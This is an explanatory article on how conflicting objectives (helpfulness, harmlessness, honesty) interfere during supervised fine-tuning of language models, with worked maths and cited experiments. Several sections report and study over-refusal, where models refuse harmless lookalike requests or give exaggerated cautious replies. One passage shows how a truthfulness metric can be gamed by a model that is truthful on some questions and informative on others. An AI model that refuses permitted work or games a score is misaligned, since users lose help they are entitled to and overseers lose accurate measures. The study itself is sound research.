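# Interference between conflicting objectives in supervised fine-tuning for alignment

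## Supervised fine-tuning with several objectives at once

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. A developer collects prompts, pairs each one with an example of a good response, and trains the model to reproduce those responses. Developers usually have several objectives at once, such as getting the model to answer questions usefully, decline to help with crimes, and admit when it doesn't know something. Each objective tends to have its own set of examples, and training on one set can make the model worse at what another teaches. Researchers call this interference. It is easier to observe than to explain, because the same drop in a score can come from the training method, the choice of examples, or two objectives that no single response could satisfy.

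### The training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

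SFT raises this number for the example responses. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as an average over all the examples in the dataset. One example contributes

$$-\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\;-\;\cdots\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{T-1})$$

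Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the example response, and *T* is the response's length in tokens; $y_1$ is its first token, $y_2$ its second, and so on. θ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives to a token, given whatever is to the right of the bar. Because of the negative logarithm, less probable tokens add more to the loss. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

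Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. According to the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, developers mask the prompt so that only response tokens count toward the loss, and they use a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

Each training step raises the score of the example token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The loss therefore treats every alternative as wrong, whether it would have begun an equally good answer or a dangerous one. Xie and colleagues point out that real examples rarely justify this much confidence in a single token, since most prompts have many acceptable responses.

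A training step on one prompt also changes the model's output on others, because the same weights produce every output. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, uses a formula for this spillover. To a first approximation, the shift on a second prompt depends on the error on the first multiplied by a term that compares how the two prompts' outputs respond to changes in the weights. If they respond alike, the change carries over to the second prompt, whether or not that is wanted. For example, the baseline in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained models on about 700 refusals aimed at one category of harmful request, with no examples of compliance, and the models began to refuse well beyond that category.

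### Turning preferences into examples

Many of the examples come from preference data, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a judgement of which response is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected a widely used set. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* one.

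To turn such a record into SFT data, a developer keeps the preferred response and discards the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, do this when they have no fine-tuned model to start from. They maximise the likelihood of the preferred completions, which is the loss above with the preferred response as *y*. The resulting example no longer shows why the judge preferred that response. Suppose a judge preferred an answer about painkillers because it warned against mixing them with alcohol, and the answer was also long and apologetic. Training on it reinforces the warning, the length and the apology equally. The example also doesn't show how good the preferred response was. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, the response to keep is the one the worker did not choose, and it may only be the less bad of two bad replies.

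When responses are rated on several objectives, fine-tuning on a single winner per prompt hides from the model where the objectives conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) counted how often two objectives favour different responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. The winner differed in 2.7% of the pairs labelled for both helpfulness and correctness, and in 77.4% of those labelled for both helpfulness and brevity. A developer who keeps only the more helpful response therefore loses almost no information about correctness but trains the model against brevity. Keeping the winner for each objective would instead produce label conflict, in which the same prompt has two incompatible targets.

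When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model of 350 million parameters on the preferred responses from Anthropic's data, the rejected responses became more probable along with the preferred ones. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) argues instead that a gain for the preferred response reduces confidence in every other response, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. But this constraint only requires the other responses to lose probability in total. A rejected response that shares the preferred one's topic and tone can become more probable while unrelated strings become less probable, and this seems to be what happened in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

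### Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

The three usual objectives come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them: a helpful model provides useful and relevant information, an honest one is truthful and open about its limits, and a harmless one avoids dangerous, biased or offensive content.

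On many prompts, the same answer can be honest, helpful and harmless. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, includes the question "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" GPT-3 answered that coughing can help. The answer "No, call an ambulance" is true, gives the person what they need, and may prevent a death.

On other prompts, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a request for the home address of a named US senator. A response that supplied an address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a refusal scored −0.46 and 15.13. Honesty can also conflict with these objectives, as when a doctor's assistant has to convey a distressing diagnosis.

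The names of alignment objectives are loosely defined, so in practice an objective is whatever a particular dataset rewards or a particular test measures. Huang and colleagues find that "honesty" is used to mean factual accuracy, admitting what one does not know, or objectivity without flattery. A model can improve on one of these without improving on the others. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

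### Mixtures, stages and other methods

A developer with several datasets can shuffle them together. The training loss is then a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k \mathcal{L}_k$, where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the SFT loss on dataset *k* and $w_k$ is its weight, usually set by how many examples the dataset contributes. Each update combines the gradients of these losses, which determine how the model's parameters change. When two gradients point in opposing directions, which is called gradient conflict, an update that lowers the loss on one dataset can raise it on the other.

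The alternative is to train in stages, one dataset after another. The loss in the second stage contains no term for the first, so nothing directly protects what the model learned earlier. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a baseline that trains for harmlessness first and usefulness second with a method that optimises both jointly. It also reports a less expected problem with staged training, which is that the model learned its second task worse from clean data than from data that included some harmful examples. The paper's explanation is that safety training had left the model less able to adapt, and that the harmful examples undid part of that training. This interpretation fits the result but was offered after the fact.

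SFT is seldom the only method in use, and much of the evidence about interference comes from its neighbours.

A *reward model* is a model trained to score responses as human judges would. In the common version, which Rafailov and colleagues describe, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

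In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the language model generates its own responses, which are scored, often by a reward model. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to the original. Unlike SFT, RL can make a specific bad response less likely by giving it a low score when the model generates it.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the sampling. It works on the preference pairs themselves. For any response *y*, let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model in training gives to *y*, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. DPO then minimises

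$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and β a setting that controls how far the model may drift. The loss shrinks as $g(y_w)$ rises above $g(y_l)$. The rejected response, which SFT throws away, is half of the formula.

A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) is a small addition to a model's weights, formed as the product of two thin matrices. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only the adapter, which works with any training loss. Adapters take little storage, so a developer can keep a separate one for each objective with the same base model and blend them later.

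### Two yardsticks for interference

Interference is a loss on one objective caused by training for another. Researchers measure this loss against either the starting model, before the training in question, or a specialist, which is a model trained for a single objective. The invented scores below (higher is better) show how much the two comparisons can differ. Each specialist trained only on the objective in its row, and the mixed model trained on all three.

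| Objective | Starting model | Specialist | Mixed model | Change from start | Gap to specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 40 | 70 | 60 | +20 | −10 |
| Harmlessness | 80 | 95 | 72 | −8 | −23 |
| Honesty | 50 | 44 | 47 | −3 | +3 |

Harmlessness was worse than in both the starting model and the specialist. Helpfulness rose by 20 points over the starting model, but the other two objectives seem to have reduced the gain by 10 points. A developer who compares the result only with the starting model would miss this interference. Honesty fell, but it fell further in the specialist, so the honesty examples themselves probably caused the drop, and training on the other data did not make it worse.

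Real results show the same split. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chat and coding preferences, using preference optimisation rather than SFT. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the model trained on the plain mixture scored 39.74%, above the starting model (35.30%) but below the chat specialist (43.44%). On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it scored 37.77%, below the starting model (49.90%), the coding specialist (52.16%) and even the chat specialist (44.60%), which had trained on no coding preferences. The average over four tests fell only from 36.08% to 35.14%, so it does not reveal the 12-point fall on MBPP.

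Comparing the mixed model with the specialist is a more demanding test, but it has two problems. If both models train for the same number of steps, the mixed model trains less on each objective, and part of the gap is due to this dilution. The specialist may also not be the best model on its own objective. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The mixed model often did worse than the specialists, which the paper attributes to interference. But on the harder helpfulness tests, such as factual accuracy and precise instruction-following, the model trained on harmlessness beat the one trained on helpfulness.

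### Interference, trade-offs and forgetting

A trade-off, in the strict sense, is a limit that no training method could avoid, because no available response fully serves both objectives. The senator's address is an example, since the model can only supply it or withhold it. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) uses another, in which a model rewrites online comments to preserve the wording while removing clues to the writer's age or occupation, and sometimes the wording itself is the clue. The same paper also pairs mathematical correctness with rules about format and length, but a response can usually satisfy both. A model that gets worse at arithmetic while learning to obey a word limit has therefore probably suffered interference rather than a trade-off.

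The Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, helps describe this distinction. Moving along the front means accepting a trade-off. If a model is inside the front, better training could improve it on at least one objective without making it worse on the others. Nobody knows where the true front lies for a language model, so researchers plot the best results they have so far, and a better method can move the plotted front.

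Many prompts that seem to set objectives against each other involve only a mild trade-off. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* also includes a request for help with a phishing website. A flat refusal with a legal warning scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness, while a refusal that offered legitimate guidance scored 11.81 and 12.31. The second response gave up some harmlessness but gained nearly three times as much helpfulness. If the training data contain only flat refusals, the model learns to give up more helpfulness than it needs to. Bai and colleagues found something similar in their reward models. Models trained on both datasets learned both qualities, the larger ones better than the smaller, even though models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other.

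Forgetting is the loss of learned behaviour when a model later trains on something else. It can produce interference, especially in staged training, even when the objectives do not conflict. For example, a model fine-tuned on cookery questions may refuse fewer harmful requests simply because the new data contained no examples of refusal. One way to check whether the objectives conflict is to mix some of the old examples back into the training data. If the old behaviour returns without making the new behaviour worse, the objectives were compatible.

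### How researchers score each objective

Researchers usually report helpfulness as a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge (now mostly another language model) prefers the model's response to an opponent's. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Hong and colleagues report that one of their models won 71.80% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model and 6.35% of comparisons with GPT-4, though the judge also changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4-turbo. Other researchers report reward-model scores, which are sensitive to the form of a response. Tsoi and Dönmez saw an apparent conflict between helpfulness and other objectives in models that wrote long, repetitive answers. Suppressing the repetition, without any retraining, raised both scores.

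The standard measure of harmlessness is the share of responses to risky prompts that a classifier labels unsafe, so a model can score well by giving useless responses. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) starts from the claim that SFT makes conflicting objectives interfere with each other. One of its tables includes a model with only 3.2% unsafe answers but a win rate of 6.8%.

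Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, is meant to measure that failure. Models often refuse these requests because they resemble harmful ones. Someone has to decide which requests are harmless, and the decision can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Huang and colleagues give the example of a request for a post encouraging people to build a strong national defence. The request is innocuous by itself, but straight after a refused request to promote militaristic aggression, it may be the same request in politer words. A test that presents each prompt alone would count a refusal as an error.

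Honesty tests need a way to score non-answers. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. They therefore also record whether each answer is informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

Later work often uses a fine-tuned model as the judge, and *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) found in a blind human check that such a judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. The way the two scores are combined matters more. Kashyap and colleagues multiply the overall rate of truthful answers by the overall rate of informative ones. In the original test, 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, and another 42% were informative but false. Its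 informative rate was therefore 63%, and multiplying that by its truthful rate of 58% gives about 37%, well above the 21% of answers that were both. A model can raise this product by being truthful on some questions and informative on others, so one that has learned to stay silent when it knows the answer and guess when it doesn't can still get a respectable score.

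## What theory says about training on a mixture

Training on a mixture of datasets can cause interference in two ways. One is label conflict, in which the data contain incompatible responses to prompts that the model cannot tell apart. The other is spillover through shared weights, which can occur even when the model can tell the prompts apart. A larger model or longer training can remove spillover, but label conflict remains unless the data are changed.

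### Label conflict

Suppose 100 training examples have the same prompt, a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Seventy of them come from a helpfulness dataset and give an answer. Thirty come from a safety dataset and refuse. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat all the answers as one text and all the refusals as another. If the model refuses with probability *q* and otherwise answers, the average loss is

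$$L(q) = -0.7\,\log(1-q)\;-\;0.3\,\log q$$

The slope of this function, $0.7/(1-q) - 0.3/q$, is zero at *q* = 0.3, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A model that refuses half the time has a loss of 0.693, and one that refuses 1% of the time has a loss of 1.389. The model with the lowest loss therefore refuses 30% of the time, and someone who asks it the same question several times is likely to get both refusals and answers.

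A cautious partial answer might serve both objectives better, such as one that names the dangerous combinations but leaves out the quantities. If no example contains such an answer, giving it probability *c* and dividing the rest 70/30 as before raises the loss to $0.611 - \log(1-c)$, which is 0.716 when *c* is 0.1. By contrast, a model trained to predict a number with squared-error loss does learn a compromise. If its data contain 0 seventy times and 1 thirty times, it settles on 0.3, which appears nowhere in the data. SFT averages the probabilities of responses and cannot average their content. Label conflict can therefore make a model serve the two objectives worse than the objectives themselves require, since a better response may exist that neither dataset includes.

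Experiments with contradictory facts show this split when it is nearly even. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicted the first about a university or an employer. They trained four language models on these texts with the usual next-token loss. GPT-2 XL gave the two contradictory facts average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models also split almost evenly. Models trained without the contradictions gave the single fact a probability of 0.60 to 0.66, so recall was imperfect even without a conflict.

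Models can learn uneven proportions too. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on completions sampled from known mathematical distributions. The models became much better at producing outputs in the intended proportions, including for families of distributions not in the training data.

If the developer samples from the model's probabilities, the model refuses three times in ten, but if the developer always takes the most probable option, it never refuses and the thirty safety examples have no visible effect. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that matching frequencies is a poor policy for accuracy, because a model that is more than 50% confident in an answer is right most often if it always gives that answer. If answering is right in 70% of cases and refusing in the other 30%, a model that matches these frequencies is right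 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always answers is right 70% of the time. But a developer who thinks a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal may not want the model to always give the majority response either.

A real dataset is more likely to contain 100 wordings of roughly the same request than 100 copies of one prompt, and a large model can memorise which wording went with which response. Its training loss then falls below 0.611, but its response to a new wording depends on accidental resemblances to the wordings it memorised. Pham and colleagues saw this kind of instability when they put each question to their models in five wordings. GPT-2 XL ranked each of the two facts first at least once for 49% of the people with contradictory biographies, and the other models did so for 65% to 69%.

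A developer can resolve the conflict by choosing one response or by giving the model the missing information. For example, if the refusals came from a product for children, stating this in the prompt would let the model learn both behaviours.

### Gradient conflict

The gradient of a loss, written ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on objective *i* moves the weights a small distance against its gradient, from θ to $\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_i$, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in the loss on objective *j* is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

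$$L_j(\theta-\eta\nabla L_i) - L_j(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_i,\nabla L_j\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on *i* also improves *j* if the sum is positive, but makes *j* worse if it is negative, meaning the gradients conflict.

In a mixture, both objectives contribute to every step, so conflicting gradients don't necessarily make either loss rise. With equal weights, the loss on *i* changes by about $-\eta\,(\lVert\nabla L_i\rVert^2+\langle\nabla L_i,\nabla L_j\rangle)$, where the first term is the squared length of the gradient of $L_i$. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 5 and point 120 degrees apart, so their inner product is −2.5. The loss with the short gradient rises by 1.5η, while the other falls by 22.5η. If both gradients had length 1 at the same angle,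 both losses would fall, though more slowly than without the conflict. Whether a loss rises therefore depends on the sizes of the gradients as well as their directions. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on interference in SFT that grows with gradient size.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect on refusals. It represents each prompt by two features. The first is 1 if the prompt mentions something that sounds dangerous, and the second is 1 if the user wants to cause harm. A harmful prompt is (1, 1), and a harmless lookalike, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, is (1, 0). The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a refusal logit *z*, which it converts to a refusal probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both weights start at 0, so it refuses every prompt with probability 0.5.

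Training the model to refuse the harmful prompt gives a gradient of (−0.5, −0.5). One step with η = 1 moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5). The harmful prompt's logit rises to 1 and its refusal probability to 0.73. The lookalike's logit rises to 0.5 and its refusal probability to 0.62, although the lookalike was never in the training data. If the model should answer the lookalike, the gradient of the lookalike's loss is (0.5, 0), and its inner product with the first gradient is −0.25. The rule predicts that this loss will rise by 0.25, and the actual rise is 0.28.

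If we add the lookalike to the training data with "answer" as its target, the two gradients sum to (0, −0.5) and the step moves the weights to (0, 0.5). The lookalike's refusal probability stays at 0.5, but the harmful prompt's logit rises only to 0.5, half as much as before. After this one step, a developer would see a typical case of interference, in which the model makes fewer needless refusals but also refuses harmful requests less strongly.

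This interference is temporary. A second step brings the refusal probability to 0.68 for the harmful prompt and down to 0.47 for the lookalike. Weights of (−4, 8) would give 0.98 and 0.02, and further training moves the model toward solutions like this. The model can fit both examples because the second feature separates them. Without that feature, the prompts would be identical and their refusal probabilities would stay at 0.5.

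A negative inner product between gradients does not distinguish these two situations, because label conflict also produces opposing gradients. In the 70/30 example, when the model refuses with probability 0.3, each of the 70 answers pushes the refusal logit down by 0.3 and each of the 30 refusals pushes it up by 0.7. These total 21 in each direction, so training has converged even though the gradients still conflict completely.

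### How an update spreads to other prompts

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this spillover down into three factors. Their decomposition gives the change in the model's log-probabilities on one prompt, $x_o$, after a training step on another prompt, $x_u$, with the response $y_u$:

$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x_o)\;\approx\;-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

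The formula applies to one token at a time, and the contributions of the tokens in a longer response add up. $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training prompt, meaning the model's current probability for each token minus the target, which is 1 for the example's token and 0 for the rest. $\mathcal{K}$ is the similarity between the two prompts, which is large when the same weights matter for both. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

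In the two-weight model, each factor is a single number. The error on the harmful prompt is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the prompt's similarity to the lookalike is 1, and $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.5. The formula predicts that the log-probability of refusing the lookalike will rise by 0.25, and it actually rises by 0.22.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network also became more likely to call a 9 a "4", while its output on a 0 hardly changed. These effects accumulated between similar-looking digits as training continued, then faded as the network approached convergence. The error term explains the fading, because training on an example the network already gets right has almost no effect on its outputs for other examples.

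Ren also followed individual examples in a small artificial dataset with three classes. When an example's label disagreed with those of its neighbours, the network's prediction first moved toward the neighbours' labels and only later toward the example's own label. Similarly, the prediction for a lookalike labelled "answer" among many refusals should move toward refusal first and toward answering later. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so a developer may stop while the model still refuses the lookalike, even though a longer run would have corrected it.

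*Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the decomposition to refusals in real language models, fine-tuning three of them on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled them. Early in training, the smallest model gave a refusal a probability of about 10% even for ordinary prompts, such as a request to explain how hurricanes form. In the two-weight model, training would not have changed the refusal probability for a prompt with neither feature, so real prompts evidently have more in common than a few suspicious words.

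The same researchers measured $\mathcal{K}$ during training and found that the similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes stayed high throughout. They conclude that training inevitably makes the model more likely to refuse lookalikes. That follows for their mixture, which included no set of lookalikes paired with answers, but not in general. In the two-weight model, the similarity also never changes, yet training separates the two prompts once the lookalike has its own example.

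Spillover can also affect honesty. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model trained on the answer to one question may use facts or phrases from that answer when responding to another question, which would explain some of the false statements that appear after fine-tuning.

### What a weighted sum can miss

Besides weighting the losses in a mixture, developers often use weighted sums of reward-model scores to select responses. Some good compromises cannot win under any choice of weights. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with these invented scores:

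| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |
| Partial answer | 4 | 4 |
| Full answer | 10 | 0 |

No other response beats the partial answer on both objectives, so it lies on the Pareto front. If helpfulness has weight *w* and harmlessness 1 − *w*, the weighted scores are 10(1 − *w*) for the refusal, 4 for the partial answer and 10*w* for the full answer. For any *w*, at least one of the refusal and the full answer scores 5 or more, so the partial answer never has the highest score. If it had scored 6 on both objectives, it would have had the highest score for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

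In general, the outcome depends on the shape of the front. A front is concave if it bends inward, so that balanced results are worse than points on a straight line between the extremes. Results with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the best such line that reaches a concave front touches it at an end. An extreme result therefore has the best weighted sum.

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) demonstrates the same problem with losses. In a version with one adjustable number *x*, the losses are $1-e^{-(x-1)^2}$ and $1-e^{-(x+1)^2}$. The balanced choice, *x* = 0, gives 0.63 on each, for a total of 1.26. Choosing *x* = 1 gives 0 and 0.98, so the total is lower but one loss is almost as high as it can be. In the paper's 100 runs on this kind of problem, the weighted-sum method found only extreme solutions.

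The weighted sum has some merit here. A model that refuses half the time and answers fully half the time averages 5 on both objectives in the table, which beats the partial answer's 4. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) also proposes this kind of randomisation to reach trade-offs that weighted sums miss. But each user gets only one response, and a developer may reasonably prefer a consistent 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10.

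Weighted sums also hide differences between responses. With equal weights, a response that scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness ties with one that scores 1 and 9. Gu, Wang and colleagues object to weighted scores for this reason in *ParetoHqD* and select their training data differently. If a developer keeps every response with a weighted score of at least 5, both responses enter the training set. If their prompts are similar, the selection rule has created a label conflict.

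Gu and colleagues also argue that concave fronts may arise in alignment, but this doesn't follow from the form of the SFT loss. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) cites the theorem that if every loss is convex, some choice of loss weights reaches each point on the Pareto front. (A convex function's graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points.) The SFT loss is convex in the model's logits, though not in its parameters. In the 70/30 example, changing the share of refusals from 0 to 100% moves the refusal probability through every value in between, so the weighted sum can reach every trade-off between refusing and answering. The partial answer is absent because no training example contains one.

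The trade-offs that a weighted mixture can reach also depend on the network's capacity. Hu and colleagues study linear networks in which several tasks share one layer and each task has its own output weights. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, one set of weights gives every task its lowest possible loss, so the Pareto front is a single point and any weighting of the tasks reaches it. In a narrower network, the tasks must share limited capacity. The achievable combinations of losses then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced optimum can lie in a dip where the surfaces meet, which no weighting reaches.

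### Assumptions that fail in large networks

The first-order rule describes one small step. Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way, so two objectives that conflict at the start may reinforce each other later, or the reverse. Ren's analysis of longer runs assumes that the similarities between prompts keep roughly the same ranking. In the digit experiment, the ranking was fairly stable even though the similarities changed a lot.

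How well this theory holds for a language model depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that if a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, fine-tuning behaves like a simpler model in which the similarities are fixed. The theory is therefore more reliable for light fine-tuning than for long runs at high learning rates.

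Both formulas also assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight, so a prediction based on raw gradients can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose two objectives have gradients (3, 1) and (1, −2). Their inner product is 1, so a plain step on the first objective should help the second. Adam's first step rescales (3, 1) to roughly (1, 1), whose inner product with (1, −2) is −1, so training on the first objective now harms the second.

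Results from reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found interference between objectives whose gradients did not strongly conflict, and they explain it with a rule based on the covariance of the objectives' scores.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem about weighted sums gives no guarantee for real fine-tuning. That doesn't mean the Pareto front is concave. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) argues that very large models may avoid the problem, because with some parameters reserved for each task they can reach zero training loss on all tasks at once. A chat model has no such reserved parameters and has to recognise from the prompt which behaviour to use.

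### Predictions

According to the theory, a larger model should suffer less from competition between datasets whose prompts it can tell apart. Size should make no difference to a true label conflict, because the minimum loss of 0.611 in the 70/30 example doesn't depend on the number of weights. The prediction applies only to the training data, so a model large enough to fit every example may still refuse a lookalike prompt it wasn't trained on.

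Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 reasoning problems, on reversed versions of the same problems, or on both sets together. For example, if the original problem asks for the energy of a gas's molecules given its temperature, the reversed one asks for the temperature given the energy. The questions differ, so a capable model should be able to learn both. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests.

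| Model size | Forward only | Reverse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 25.9% | 27.5% | 23.1% |
| 7 billion | 42.6% | 46.6% | 31.5% |
| 14 billion | 50.6% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

Only the largest model trained on the mixture beat its counterpart trained on forward problems alone. That fits the prediction, but the loss relative to the better specialist did not decline steadily with size. It was 4.4 points at 3 billion parameters, 15.1 at 7 billion and 3.8 at 14 billion. The mixture contained all the examples from both sets, so a shortage of data does not explain the loss. Deng and colleagues also found that models trained on the mixture gave the right response only slightly more probability per token than the response to the reversed question. They suggest that conflicting training signals were responsible, though poor separation between the two kinds of question would produce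 the same pattern.

Interference should last longer when two prompts are harder for the model to separate. Suppose the second feature of the harmful prompt in the two-weight model is 0.1 instead of 1. Training on that prompt alone raises its refusal logit by 0.505 in the first step. Training on it together with the lookalike raises the logit by 0.005. The model could still separate the prompts in principle, but in a short training run the result would look like a label conflict.

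*Discern Truth from Falsehood* proves, under assumptions about how the network's later layers behave, that making the internal representations of two prompts less alike lowers the upper limit on spillover between them. In the paper's experiments, models learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes before learning to refuse, and over-refusal fell while most of the safety gains remained.

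Adding lookalikes with answers should reduce over-refusal but slow early progress on harmful prompts. The proportions matter early in training. If the two-weight model trains on three harmful prompts for every lookalike and sums their gradients, the first step still raises the lookalike's refusal probability from 0.5 to 0.73. With equal numbers, it stays at 0.5. Longer training fits both kinds of prompt in either case. A lasting drop in performance on harmful prompts after adding lookalikes would therefore suggest that the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, or that the labellers disagreed about which prompts were harmful.

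## Experiments that mix helpfulness and safety data

If training a model on refusals also makes it refuse similar but harmless requests, changing the amount or kind of safety data should change how often it does so. Researchers have tested this since 2022, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, 2,000 safety examples made a model mishandle more than half of a set of harmless questions. In another, a developer used up to 100,000 safety examples without significantly reducing helpfulness.

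### The first mixtures

Bai and colleagues trained preference models (their name for reward models) on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, in steps of 10%. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons so that dataset size couldn't explain the results. The worse-than-chance accuracy described earlier came from models at the two ends of this range, which had learned rules that usually pick the wrong response on the kind of comparison they hadn't been trained on. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons probably learns to favour whichever response goes along with the request, which is the wrong choice when someone asks for help with a bank robbery.

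The exact proportions mattered less for large models. Their average accuracy rose steeply once the mixture contained some of both kinds of data and then stayed nearly flat, while small models did best with a specific mixture in the middle. Large models were also less sensitive to the weights of the losses. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a large model first identifies the kind of prompt and then applies the matching standard. Adding comparisons of text summaries to the mixture did not hurt the performance of large models, so training on several objectives does not always cause interference.

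When Bai and colleagues used these models, which only score responses, to train assistants with reinforcement learning, many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The assistants' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the human data, while their helpfulness scores were only typical. Bai and colleagues think refusing is easier to learn than helping. Because the crowdworkers had picked out the worse responses, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but rarely what a skilled reply looked like. Bai and colleagues would have preferred the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

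In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with SFT. They took 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses written by GPT-3.5, most of them refusals. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 7 billion. Without safety data, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its responses much less harmful.

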